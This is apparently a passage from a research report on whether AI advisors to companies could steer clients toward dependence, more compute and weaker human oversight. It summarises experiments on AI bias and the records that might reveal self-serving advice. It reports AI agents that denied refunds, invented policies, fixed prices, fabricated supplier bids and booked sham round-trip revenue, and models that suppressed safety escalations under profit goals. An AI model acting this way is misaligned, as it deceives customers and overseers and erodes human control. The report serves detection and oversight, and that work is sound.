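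Some evidence points the other way. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the August 2026 edition of McKinsey's annual survey of companies about AI, reports that 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. If a rival's system can rebuild the wholesaler's ordering software in a few weeks, plan B with a replacement might be worth 98, which would shrink the margin from 23 to 5. AI may therefore make a company less dependent on particular suppliers while its dependence on AI in general keeps growing. It would do less to replace the knowledge that the company lost when its planners left.

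### More compute

The usual business case for compute is that a system gives better results if it runs more often or works longer on each problem. The wholesaler might forecast demand every hour instead of every night, and compare thousands of purchasing plans instead of a dozen. It would throw away fewer expired goods and run out of fewer items.

Companies mostly buy compute by paying a developer or cloud provider according to use, often counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. As companies buy more, chips spend more time running the model, often as many copies at once, which would benefit an advisor that valued being run. The developer and its later models also benefit, because whatever the developer keeps after its costs can help pay for training the next model.

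A single client adds very little to an AI developer's revenue. If the developer earns $50 billion a year, a client that adds $5 million to its AI budget raises that revenue by 0.01%. An advisor would have to care a great deal about its developer's income to bias its advice for that amount. The gain becomes large only if the same model gives the same advice to thousands of companies, since 10,000 such clients would double the developer's revenue. So this motive makes most sense for a developer that trains all the copies, or for a system that expects its copies elsewhere to recommend the same thing.

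Who controls the compute also matters more than how much there is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country's power will come to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. That holds for a government that decides what its chips do, but an advisor does not necessarily gain power when its client buys chips. An advisor with some other aim could use ten chips on which it may start any job it chooses, but a thousand chips that run stock forecasts on a schedule set by the company's engineers would be of no use to it.

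A large purchase can therefore serve the advisor less than a small one. Suppose the wholesaler spends $50 million on a data centre that can run any supplier's model. This makes it less dependent on its advisor, and if the project disappoints, it can rent out the capacity or sell the chips for part of what they cost. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, the investment is partly reversible and is not specific to the present advisor. Now suppose it spends $2 million on a contract that works only with the advisor's model and lets the system decide how to use the capacity. This smaller purchase gives the advisor much more. Someone looking for self-serving advice would learn more from the terms of such purchases than from the total spent.

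Compute costs money every month, so profit and the advisor's interest diverge sooner here than they do with dependence. Suppose the first $1 million a year of compute adds $3 million to the wholesaler's earnings before the cost of compute, the second adds $1.2 million and the third adds $0.7 million. The company should stop at $2 million, because it then gains $2.2 million after paying for the compute, compared with $1.9 million if it buys the third. But a board that asks whether its AI spending pays will hear that $3 million brought in $4.9 million, and may well approve. To catch the waste, it would have to ask what the third million brought in.

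McKinsey's survey gives a rough idea of how closely companies look. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, it ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

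Spending is harder to determine because the survey measured shares of a budget rather than sums. According to Lider's *AI sve više ulazi u kompanije, ali još ne donosi očekivanu zaradu*, a Croatian report on the results, 28% of respondents said their organisations spend more than a tenth of their information and communications technology budget on AI. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that most organisations plan to invest more.

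The effect on earnings is much weaker. The Tribune's *AI adoption surges* reports that 37% of respondents said AI had contributed positively to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as in 2025. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and called its effect significant, yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. These are the respondents' own estimates, and McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, has no obvious reason to understate the returns.

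The other 63% have not necessarily wasted their money. Some may be too early in a project to see results, and others may be unable to separate the effect of AI from everything else. But if most organisations cannot point to a return, a purchase that served the advisor would not look unusual for lacking one.

More reassuringly, one in five respondents to the same McKinsey survey said their organisation limits its use of AI because of running costs, including the cost of tokens, Lider reports. Of the three moves, spending more on compute is probably the hardest to push far beyond what pays, because the organisation sees the cost immediately, as a number.

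### Weaker oversight

The business case against human review is that it is expensive and usually changes nothing. Suppose that 20 buyers at the wholesaler approve every large order the AI system proposes, at a cost of $2 million a year. They change one order in several hundred, and those changes save less than the buyers' wages. Approval also delays each order by a day. An honest advisor asked to cut costs would almost certainly mention this review.

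If the buyers left, a misaligned advisor's proposals would take effect as written, which is a benefit an honest advisor would not care about. The buyers are also among the few people left who understand purchasing well enough to judge whether a different system would do better, so removing them would increase dependence on the advisor.

Removing the buyers costs the company money when a rare mistake gets through that they would have stopped. Suppose they would stop one $60 million mistake every 50 years, on average. The expected loss without them is $1.2 million a year, so the company comes out $0.8 million a year ahead by letting them go. If the mistake would have cost $150 million, the expected loss is $3 million a year, and the company ends up $1 million a year worse off.

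In both cases, the chance of ten years passing without such a mistake is about 82%, and shareholders would then see a saving of $20 million in the accounts. They couldn't tell from the accounts whether the company had avoided a loss of $60 million or $150 million, or whether the yearly chance of it was one in 50 or one in 500.

A good record on routine work is also weak evidence of how an advisor will act in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in about one year out of 43. Systems that learn from data therefore have few crises to learn from, and each differs in detail from the last. Meanwhile, people come to trust AI through its work on common tasks, where mistakes do little harm. For example, a wholesaler whose system has placed a million ordinary orders correctly has learned very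 little about what the system will do in a pandemic.

Removing all review is seldom the most profitable option. If the wholesaler keeps four of the 20 buyers to review only the largest orders, it spends $0.4 million and saves $1.6 million. If those four would catch the rare mistake, keeping them is more profitable than removing everyone, whichever loss figure is correct. An honest advisor would then recommend keeping them, but the company's interest would conflict with that of a self-serving advisor, which would prefer to have no reviewers left.

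The compromise has a weakness in that it assumes the company knows where the rare mistake will occur. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that supervisors generally learn only after a financial crisis which data would have been most useful. The wholesaler's disaster may come from 10,000 small orders that are all wrong in the same way, while its four buyers study the large ones.

Weaker review can benefit shareholders financially even when it does more harm than good overall. Take a smaller company, worth $90 million, with the same 20 buyers and the same one-in-50 chance of a $150 million loss. The loss would bankrupt it, but shareholders can lose only the $90 million their shares are worth. Their expected loss is $1.8 million a year, less than the $2 million saved on wages. Lenders, suppliers and customers would bear the other $60 million of the loss. If the company must keep all the buyers or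 none, an advisor that served only the shareholders would recommend cutting them, and so would an advisor that wanted them out of its way. Lenders have a reason to object if they know about the plan.

### Weaker boards that nobody asked for

In Ferreira and Li's model, oversight weakens without anyone proposing to cut it. Shareholders choose a friendlier board so that a chief executive who has a private AI advisor will keep talking to the directors.

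The chance of a bonus makes silence more attractive to a chief executive who has access to AI. If she says nothing about a deal she cannot assess, she would earn no bonus from it without AI, but she may still earn one if she can privately ask an AI about the problem.

In the simplest version of the model, where AI solves some problems but does not make her more skilled, the best level of monitoring is

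m = (2c / J) × (h − q) / (1 + q).

Here m is the probability that the board will be free to dismiss her when it has reason to, c is the effort it takes her to find a deal, and J is how much she values keeping her job. If she cannot solve a problem, h is the chance that the directors can, and q is the chance that AI can. The formula holds for a middle range of values. Outside that range, shareholders would want a board that is always tough or one that is never tough.

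In Ferreira and Li's illustrations, 2c/J is 0.83 and h is 0.6. Without AI, q is zero and m is 0.50. If AI can solve a fifth of the problems that the chief executive can't, m falls to about 0.28. The chance that a failing chief executive faces a tough board drops by almost half, even though the AI gives worse advice than the directors.

In this result, the executive asks the directors for help instead of following the AI's advice, because they are still better at solving the problem and the friendlier board has made it safe to ask them. The AI weakens the board just by being available. The executive's job is safer, but her expected pay falls by enough to leave her no better off, and the company bears the loss from keeping weak executives longer.

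AI that makes her more skilled, instead of replacing the directors' advice, also leads to weaker monitoring, but for a different reason. She succeeds more often, so shareholders can motivate her with a smaller bonus, which gives her less reason to risk asking for help. Shareholders would still welcome this kind of AI because it raises the company's profit despite the weaker board.

If the directors' own use of AI raises their chance of solving a problem from 60% to 70%, the formula gives an m of about 0.35, so the board recovers only about a third of what it had lost. Using AI to discover problems on their own makes no difference in the model, because the chief executive would have told the directors about them anyway.

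No one in Ferreira and Li's model intends harm, but an advisor with its own goals would benefit if directors questioned the chief executive less, because she brings its plans to them. The advisor could gain this benefit without recommending anything. However, it is an inference that directors who monitor a chief executive less would also examine her plans less. The directors in the model decide whether to keep her and help with the deals she brings, but they never ask where an idea came from.

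The result also depends on privacy. Ferreira and Li assume that the company cannot keep its chief executive from using AI and that the directors cannot see whether she does. If directors could see which problems she took to the AI, consulting it would reveal as much about her as consulting them, and it would lose most of its appeal as an alternative. A rule that executives share these consultations with the board would be a small burden, and an honest advisor would have no reason to leave it out of a plan for better governance.

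## Do present AI systems bias their advice towards AI or its makers?

Present AI systems overestimate AI in some kinds of forecasts, and some treat their own makers more leniently than other companies. The experiments behind these findings did not show any system steering a company's strategy for its own benefit, but they were not designed to test for that, and most used questions much simpler than the ones a board faces.

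### Recommendations and forecasts that favour AI

For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) ran three experiments on the same 11 models. In the first, they asked for five ranked recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to pursue or what kind of company to start. None of the 20 questions, each written in five wordings, mentioned AI.

AI appeared in 75% of the lists. When it appeared, its average position was 1.23, so it usually came first. Nearly every list of start-up ideas and subjects to study included it, compared with 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

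Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI belongs in such a list. A disinterested advisor might also put AI first among start-up ideas. The wording of the questions probably affected the result too. Every question asked for the top, best or most promising options at present, and the researchers cite another study, still under review, in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

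An experiment can show bias only if there is a right answer to compare with the advice. For the second experiment, the researchers took the right answers from US Department of Labor pay records. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs that had the same occupation code, industry, state, pay level and year, and asked the models to estimate each job's annual salary. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others.

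They then swapped the job titles in 495 of these pairs and kept the occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions the same. The AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%. In the records, the AI jobs paid 2.7% more than the jobs they were paired with, so the models overestimated the relative pay of AI jobs by about 7.3% (1.102/1.027).

The benchmark uses the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation in an area, which can differ from what the employer pays. If employers exceed this rate more often for AI specialists than for other staff, a model that estimated real salaries correctly would look biased on this test.

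The third experiment avoids that problem because it does not involve pay. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a college programme awarded in a given year, and official statistics supplied the true number. Estimates for AI programmes were 28% too high relative to those for similar computing programmes (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). The percentage is sensitive to small errors because about a third of the 608 annual records show no credentials. Among programmes with a record from the year before, the excess was about 15%.

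All 11 models erred in AI's favour in both of these experiments. Their results are not 11 independent confirmations, because developers train their models on much of the same text. A shared bias would also make a second opinion from another model less useful.

Trabelsi and colleagues did not test business plans. If a forecast overstated an AI plan's return by the same 7.3%, a plan that would really return 9.5% a year would appear to return 10.2%. It would look better than a plan that relied on people and returned 10%, and shareholders would lose half a percentage point a year by choosing it.

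The evidence from research on strategy questions is more mixed. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) describe how ChatGPT, Claude and other models handled seven common business dilemmas. The models mostly recommended standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, and long-term over short-term plans, whatever the company's circumstances. They also favoured augmentation, in which AI helps staff do their work, over automation, in which it replaces them.

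A model with that last preference would probably recommend something like plan C, in which the wholesaler keeps some of its planners. Romasanta and colleagues attribute the pattern to managerial fashion and compare a language model to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

### Job candidates who would check the AI

Companies also use AI to help choose the people who will later supervise it. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 566 real résumés that did not mention AI and had a language model rewrite the opening paragraph of each in four ways. One version expressed confidence in AI. A second was sceptical, describing a candidate who knew AI well but stressed verification and human authority. A third described practical use of AI without taking a side, and a fourth left AI out. Seven models then chose between versions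 of the same résumé, so the qualifications were identical.

Every model preferred each of the other three versions of the résumé to the sceptical one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet preferred the version that left AI out by 62 percentage points, choosing the sceptical one only about one time in five. The same margin was 6 points for the older Claude 3 Haiku. Enthusiasm for AI did not reliably help, and Gemini 3 Flash preferred the neutral version to the confident one by 34 points. The models consistently penalised candidates who said they would check an AI system's work, although real differences in qualifications limit the effect when different people compete for a job.

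Mao and colleagues then simulated company boards, with GPT-4o playing every director. The boards voted on 154 proposals, some of which contained a fatal flaw such as a breach of regulations or figures that did not add up. Before voting, each board read the same analysis from an AI advisor. Boards whose directors trusted AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, while boards of sceptics approved 14.9%. Both kinds of board approved 97.5% of the sound proposals.

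The simulation is poor evidence of how people would vote, because the researchers had instructed some of the directors to trust AI, and those directors did so. The résumé experiment is stronger evidence because nobody told the models which attitude to favour. Companies rarely choose directors from résumés, but they do hire buyers, analysts and auditors that way, and these employees are often the first to notice a flawed recommendation.

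### Bad news about the maker

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favour the companies that made them. They collected 206 news stories, each damaging to one of seven AI companies, and had 21 models, three from each company, discuss the stories in response to 25 prompts. The prompts asked, for example, whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Judge models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how favourable they were in language, content and completeness. Finke and Casper had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

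Raw scores would be misleading because some models give gentle answers about everything and some stories are milder than others, so the analysis adjusted for the model, the story, the prompt and the judge. It then measured partiality, which is how much more favourable a company's models were about that company than these factors would predict. A partiality of 0 means no favouritism, while 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the model's own maker and entirely unfavourable ones about everyone else.

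| Maker | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. On the 1-to-5 scale, xAI's partiality corresponds to roughly 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's to 0.14. Someone reading a single answer would be very unlikely to notice a difference of 0.14. For Alibaba, Meta and Google, the experiment found no evidence of partiality.

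A few of the prompts asked for advice. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 received a blog post about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and it recommended keeping the subscription. Finke and Casper chose this example because the answer was unusually favourable to Anthropic, though the advice may still have been sensible. But if an AI advisor regularly told companies to stay with its own maker, it would help entrench itself.

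At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least biased. Developers may be reducing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 voiced some suspicion that it was being tested, for instance that the user was checking whether it would believe invented documents. The experiment had relatively few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also concerned reputation, so a model that plays down a scandal might still compare its maker's products fairly with a rival's.

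### Favourite sources

Choosing a supplier is closer to the decisions a company makes. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models would choose differently among news stories, research papers and products when the content was equivalent and only the named source differed. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured particular sources, and telling them to disregard the source mostly didn't stop this. Some of these preferences were reasonable. For example, the models chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics but 51% of the time for groceries.

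*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI agents choose results from websites they prefer even when those results are worse. Twelve agents searched the web in response to 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. To find which websites each model preferred or avoided, the researchers compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. They then compared pairs in which one result met exactly one fewer requirement than the other, counting the cases where the agent chose only one of the two.

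When both results came from neutral sites, the typical agent chose the worse one 19% of the time. This rose to 68% when the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, and fell to 2% when the sites were swapped. Putting a preferred site's name on an item, without changing its title or content, also made agents more likely to select it.

These preferences don't obviously benefit the models' makers. For example, all 12 models preferred Walmart, which didn't make any of them. A model with a similar preference for its maker's software could lead the wholesaler to buy an inferior product, but neither team tested that.

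### Values set by the vendor

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, examined a different limit on business advice: how far a commercial model can change its recommendation when the client's circumstances change. In a stage called alignment training, vendors fine-tune their models towards values such as safety and honesty. The client can't inspect or renegotiate these values.

Suppose that a model recommends option B with probability p₀ when the question is neutral. Park measures how far the model would have to move before it recommended the other option, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The minimum is

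κ = ½ ln(1 / [4p₀(1 − p₀)]).

The shift needed to make the model choose B only half the time, measured as KL divergence, is about 0.51 nats if it now chooses B 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. If the vendor's training allows a shift of only 1 nat, better prompting could reverse the recommendation made 90% of the time but not the other two.

In the experiments, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama made 20 choices between two defensible options and ranked a company's stakeholders. One version of Llama was from before alignment training and the other from after it. The training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation under legitimate pressure, and GPT and Claude were at least as rigid as the trained version. The training also changed which stakeholders Llama put first.

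Some rigidity is desirable, since a board should not be able to persuade its advisor to recommend fraud. The vendor's values don't necessarily serve the vendor either. A model that ranks customers' safety above shareholders' returns might even lose the vendor some clients. Park shows that a company can buy an advisor without knowing what priorities come with it, which is a weaker finding than showing that the advice is self-serving.

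### When the instruction is to make money

Companies also introduce bias through the goals they give a system. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 AI models each run a simulated vending machine business for a year and told them to maximise profit. According to Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, the models started with $500 and a small stock of snacks and drinks. They found suppliers, set prices and dealt with complaints. The instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

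Some agents denied customers refunds by calling defects normal variation, or invented company policies that ruled out returns. When four agents shared a market and could email each other, some agreed to fix prices. One cartel of three broke down after a member found another charging less than the agreed price. Soltes considers the misconduct deliberate because the agents connected it to profit in their reasoning logs.

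The agents also had to pay for the tokens they used, so thinking longer reduced their profit. Some responded by rejecting refund requests without considering them. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI systems will seek more compute whenever they can, since these agents used less when it cost the business money. But they had been told to maximise profit, and using less compute did not make them easier to replace.

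TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, finished the same kind of test with a record average of $11,182 and fabricated bids from suppliers.

Misconduct can also depend on who is on the other side of a deal. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade, AI agents managed two roasting companies, each with a revenue target of $20,000. On the first day, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two companies sell each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each would have recorded $30,000 in revenue without selling anything to anyone else. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which managed the other company, declined. When GPT-6 Astra managed both companies, they made this kind of trade in every run.

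*The Profit Alignment Problem*, by Eric So of the MIT Sloan School of Management, is closer to an advisor's work than these simulations are. In it, eight models reviewed documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products with annual revenue of $85 million. Each document contained a possible warning sign and an expert's reassurance about it. In one, the number of workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that this was still below the threshold for telling the board.

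Across 3,600 trials, the models recommended taking the matter to the board 74.4% of the time when they had no stated objective. This fell to 60.5% when they were told to maximise profitability, and to 66.0% when the instruction also spelled out the costs of missing a real problem. The share of answers that simply accepted the reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points under the plain profit instruction.

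The models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of trials. With the profit instruction, the models more often used financial arguments to dismiss the risk.

One could object that the models merely did as they were told, because a company that asks for maximum profit has asked for fewer interruptions. In reply, So argues that the instruction also warned against missing serious problems, and that few companies would want this result. The models also rated the same dangers as less severe, which supports his view, because an employer's priorities don't change how dangerous a factory is. But he concedes that the models may have taken "severity" to include the effect on the business, which would make the lower ratings less troubling. He therefore gives more weight to the fall in escalations.

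A follow-up with four models removed the warnings about excessive and insufficient escalation, leaving only the objective. Telling the models to maximise profit then raised the share of permissive answers by 8.3 percentage points, and asking for efficiency or growth raised it by 9.7 points. A safety-only objective changed it by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In the main experiment, the profit instruction raised the share of permissive answers from OpenAI's o4-mini by 20.7 percentage points, but barely changed the answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen model. In a small preliminary test, letting o4-mini reason for longer reduced the instruction's effect to about 3 points. The effect disappears when the danger is obvious, because every model then escalates. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

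If the wholesaler's advisor reports fewer problems after the board tells it to maximise profit, the board will know less about what the advisor is doing. A misaligned advisor would benefit from that, but the instruction would have the same effect on an advisor with no goals of its own. Fewer warnings are therefore poor evidence of a hidden motive, though they are a good reason to be careful about giving that instruction.

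### Do models act on the preferences they state?

When AI models choose between pairs of outcomes, their choices often fit a consistent ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such rankings also motivate models. Seven models first chose between outcomes involving different countries, religions, animal species or public policies. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted its other choices with 94% accuracy on average.

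The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations, supposedly for a competition. The two prompts for each task differed only in the outcome that a sponsor promised to pay for if the work won. The model had ranked one of these outcomes highly and the other low. Judge models compared the two pieces without seeing the promise.

The work written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so the promise made no detectable difference. The models could do better, because work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons against work written without one. They also produced worse work when winning would have funded something harmful.

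This is good evidence against treating a stated preference as a goal. It is weaker evidence about whether an advisor would steer its advice, because steering requires a choice between options, not extra effort. Zhou and Ackerman also offered the models only outcomes in the wider world, such as lives saved in a particular country, rather than any benefit to the model itself. They note that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice, though effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Preferences might therefore affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works.

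What a model says it wants may also be a poor guide to its behaviour when it has something to gain. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict how they would act in the final round of several games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. Of the four outcomes compared, the predictions were most consistently wrong about the money the model itself would receive. In their work on sources, Khan and colleagues similarly found that models' stated preferences often differed from their choices.

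### Training data, developers or the system's own goals

A bias towards AI or its maker could come from the text a model learned from, from what its developer did afterwards, or from a goal of the system itself. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models absorb public enthusiasm about AI from their training data, and that training models to please users and telling them that they are AI assistants may strengthen the effect. The title swap shows that an AI title raises the salary estimate, but not which of these causes is responsible. All 11 models err in the same direction, which suggests a common cause. Shared text is the simplest candidate, though developers' similar methods would also explain the pattern.

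Shared text is a weaker explanation for partiality towards particular companies. If every model had been trained on the same flattering articles about xAI, they would all treat xAI leniently, and the analysis by Finke and Casper would attribute this to the stories instead of to xAI's models. Something must connect each model to its own maker. Finke and Casper consider three possibilities, which their experiment cannot distinguish: the developer intended the partiality, caused it by accident (for example, by training on employees' writing), or the model developed a goal of protecting its maker's reputation.

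Park's comparison of Llama before and after alignment training separates the effects of the original training text from those of the developer's later choices, because the two versions differ only in the later training. But it covers only one family of models and doesn't show whether Meta intended the changes. Outsiders can't repeat it on models whose makers keep the earlier versions private.

Song and colleagues created a preference by training agents on examples in which one source supplied the better item more often. The agents learned to favour that source. Balancing the examples reduced an existing preference. A model can therefore acquire a bias towards a name without having a goal that the bias serves, although this does not prove that commercial models acquired theirs this way. So's experiment isolates another cause, the client's instruction, because he changed nothing else in the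 prompt.

None of these experiments varied whether the system itself would gain from its advice, so they could not detect a goal of its own. A researcher could offer an advisor two plans with the same price and quality, one running on the advisor's own model and the other on a rival's. Favouring its own model could still reflect a learned preference for a familiar name, so the researcher would also have to keep the supplier the same and vary only how easily the company it advises could replace it afterwards.

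## What would accounts and filings show?

An advisor can hide its reasons, but a company must sign contracts, pay invoices and dismiss people to deepen its dependence on AI, buy more compute or weaken its oversight. These steps may leave records or patterns from which someone could infer that the advice served the advisor. Companies keep most of these records for tax, audit or legal reasons. The advisor cannot easily erase them, and an investigator can go back to them years later.

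### What each move leaves behind

| Record | Who can usually see it | Why an honest plan would leave it too |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending on chips and data centres | Anyone, though often only inside a larger total | More compute can improve forecasts |
| Long-term cloud commitments | Outsiders may see the sum if it is large, but rarely the terms | Suppliers give discounts to customers who commit |
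| Reliance on one supplier | Executives, auditors and the supplier | One system is cheaper to run than three |
| Cuts to review and compliance staff | Executives and staff; outsiders see total headcount at best | The reviewers cost more than the mistakes they catch |
| Risk statements in annual reports | Anyone | Lawyers tell companies to mention new risks |
| Board minutes | Directors and auditors | Every board keeps them |

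The medical supplies wholesaler would leave nearly all of these records. Its accounts would include redundancy payments for 200 planners, its files would hold the software contract, and its minutes would show that the directors questioned the chief executive before approving the plan. Someone with access to all of them could work out, step by step, how the company came to depend on its advisor.

But a wholesaler whose honest advisor recommended the same plan would have the same payments, contract and minutes. The records show what the company did, but they are evidence that the advice was self-serving only if self-serving advice makes such records more likely than honest advice does.

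### How much a record can prove

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after seeing a record = odds before × (share of companies with a self-serving advisor that have the record ÷ share of other companies that have it).

For illustration, suppose that 10 companies in 1,000 have a self-serving advisor, and that 90% of those and 60% of the rest spend heavily on AI. Then 9 companies with a self-serving advisor and 594 without one spend heavily. Someone who sees that a company spends heavily on AI should therefore raise the probability that it has a self-serving advisor from 1% to about 1.5% (9 in 603).

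A sign that appears in 50% of the companies with a self-serving advisor and 2% of the others is far more useful. It flags 5 companies with such an advisor and about 20 without one, so the probability that a flagged company has a self-serving advisor rises to about 20%. The sign would still miss half of the self-serving advisors.

Heavy spending also becomes a weaker sign as more companies adopt AI. Saeri and colleagues cite US census figures showing that AI use among companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. If 80% of companies with honest advisors spent heavily, seeing heavy spending would raise the probability only to 1.1%.

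Twelve independent signs as weak as the original one would push the probability past one half, but in practice the signs occur together. A company that automates its purchasing buys software, relies on whoever supplies it and needs fewer staff, so once an investigator knows about the software, the redundancies add little evidence.

A record is strong evidence of self-serving advice only if honest advisors rarely leave one like it. At the wholesaler, it might be a contract that works only with the advisor's model and lets the system decide how to use the capacity, or the dismissal of the last four reviewers when keeping them would have been more profitable. A working draft in which the advisor had costed plan C, which keeps 20 planners, would be even stronger evidence if the board paper then left that plan out. These records are all internal, and all could have innocent explanations, such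 as a wish to keep the board paper short. If honest advisors left such a record at 10% of companies instead of 2%, finding it would raise the probability that the advisor is serving its own goals to only about 5%.

When the most profitable plan also serves the AI advisor's own goals, no record of the decision itself can show whether the advisor is honest, because an honest advisor and a self-serving one would recommend the same plan and could give the same reasons.

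Repeated decisions reveal more than a single one. When two options are nearly tied on profit, an unbiased advisor should pick the one that suits it about half the time, so the chance of it doing so ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,024. If a self-serving advisor always did so, a run of ten would raise the probability that an advisor is self-serving from 1% to about 91%. That calculation leaves out advisors with a bias learned in training, which could produce the same run without having a goal. It also requires a list of the options the company rejected and an independent estimate of what each would have earned.

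### What large companies disclose

Risk statements are the easiest of these records to study because companies publish them. Saeri and colleagues studied the 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They searched the companies' websites and annual reports, had a language model code the relevant passages, and had people check the result for every company and risk. They also invited the companies to correct any errors, and 16 replied.

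Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the 1,000 largest, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%.

Loss of human agency, the category closest to this report's subject, includes handing key decisions to AI systems and letting them reduce human control. Four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it, all in the information sector, which covers software, media and telecommunications. None of the 100 companies in the random sample did. That gives an estimate of 0.4% for the 1,000 largest, though the true share could be as high as 3.1%. Slightly more companies acknowledged overreliance on AI, with 6% of the 100 largest and an estimated 1.5% of the 1,000 largest doing so.

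A company may manage a risk that its report never mentions, so an omission proves little. An acknowledgement is hardly more informative. A statement about losing control of decisions to AI could show that a careful board has considered the risk, or a lawyer could have copied it from another company's report. Many companies described measures against AI risks but rarely said which risk a measure addressed.

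Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks, with additions for their sector and their role in developing or using AI, and to link each measure to a risk. They cite research on British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report emissions. Disclosure rules can therefore change what companies do. But this example involves something companies can measure, and a company can't report whose goals its AI advisor serves if it doesn't know.

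### What investors price

Investors might notice a risk that companies leave out of their reports. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether shares more exposed to news about AI risks earn higher returns. Economists call a risk "priced" when shares more exposed to it earn higher returns, which compensate investors for holding shares that do badly at bad times.

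The test had four steps.

1. Shen collected 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a risk term.
2. A statistical model sorted these articles into 18 topics, 14 of which had enough to do with AI risk. Shen matched the 14 topics to seven broad domains in the MIT AI Risk Repository, the catalogue that Saeri and colleagues also used.
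3. For each domain with a match, Shen built a daily measure of news coverage and removed the part that earlier coverage predicted.
4. Shen then estimated how strongly each share moved with the surprises, and compared the following month's returns on the most and least exposed shares.

Only the misinformation domain was reliably priced. Buying the most exposed fifth of shares and selling the least exposed fifth earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month after adjustment for standard factors such as company size. Without that adjustment, the return was 0.43% a month and not statistically significant. A second method, which estimated the reward for exposure across all shares at once, gave a positive and significant result in all 30 versions. Privacy and security, malicious use, and social and environmental harm showed no reliable effect.

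The "misinformation" label is somewhat misleading, because the measure comes from a single topic about elections, government policy and AI regulation. It peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, and Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear AI policy is. Investors seem to care about the rules for AI, but this is weak evidence about whether they care who benefits from an advisor's recommendations.

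The study did not test the two domains that matter most for that question. One covers overreliance and loss of human agency, and the other covers misalignment and technical failures. None of the 14 topics matched either domain closely enough to receive any weight, so Shen could not compare news about these risks with returns. The results therefore give no evidence about whether investors notice them.

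Even a test of those domains could miss a self-serving advisor at one company. Investors demand extra return only for risks they cannot diversify away, and someone who owns shares in 500 companies loses little if one of them gets bad advice. That company's share price should still fall by the expected loss, but Shen's method does not measure this. If all 500 companies used the same advisor, they would share the risk from its bias, and the method could detect that risk if newspapers had written about it.

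### The backdating of stock options

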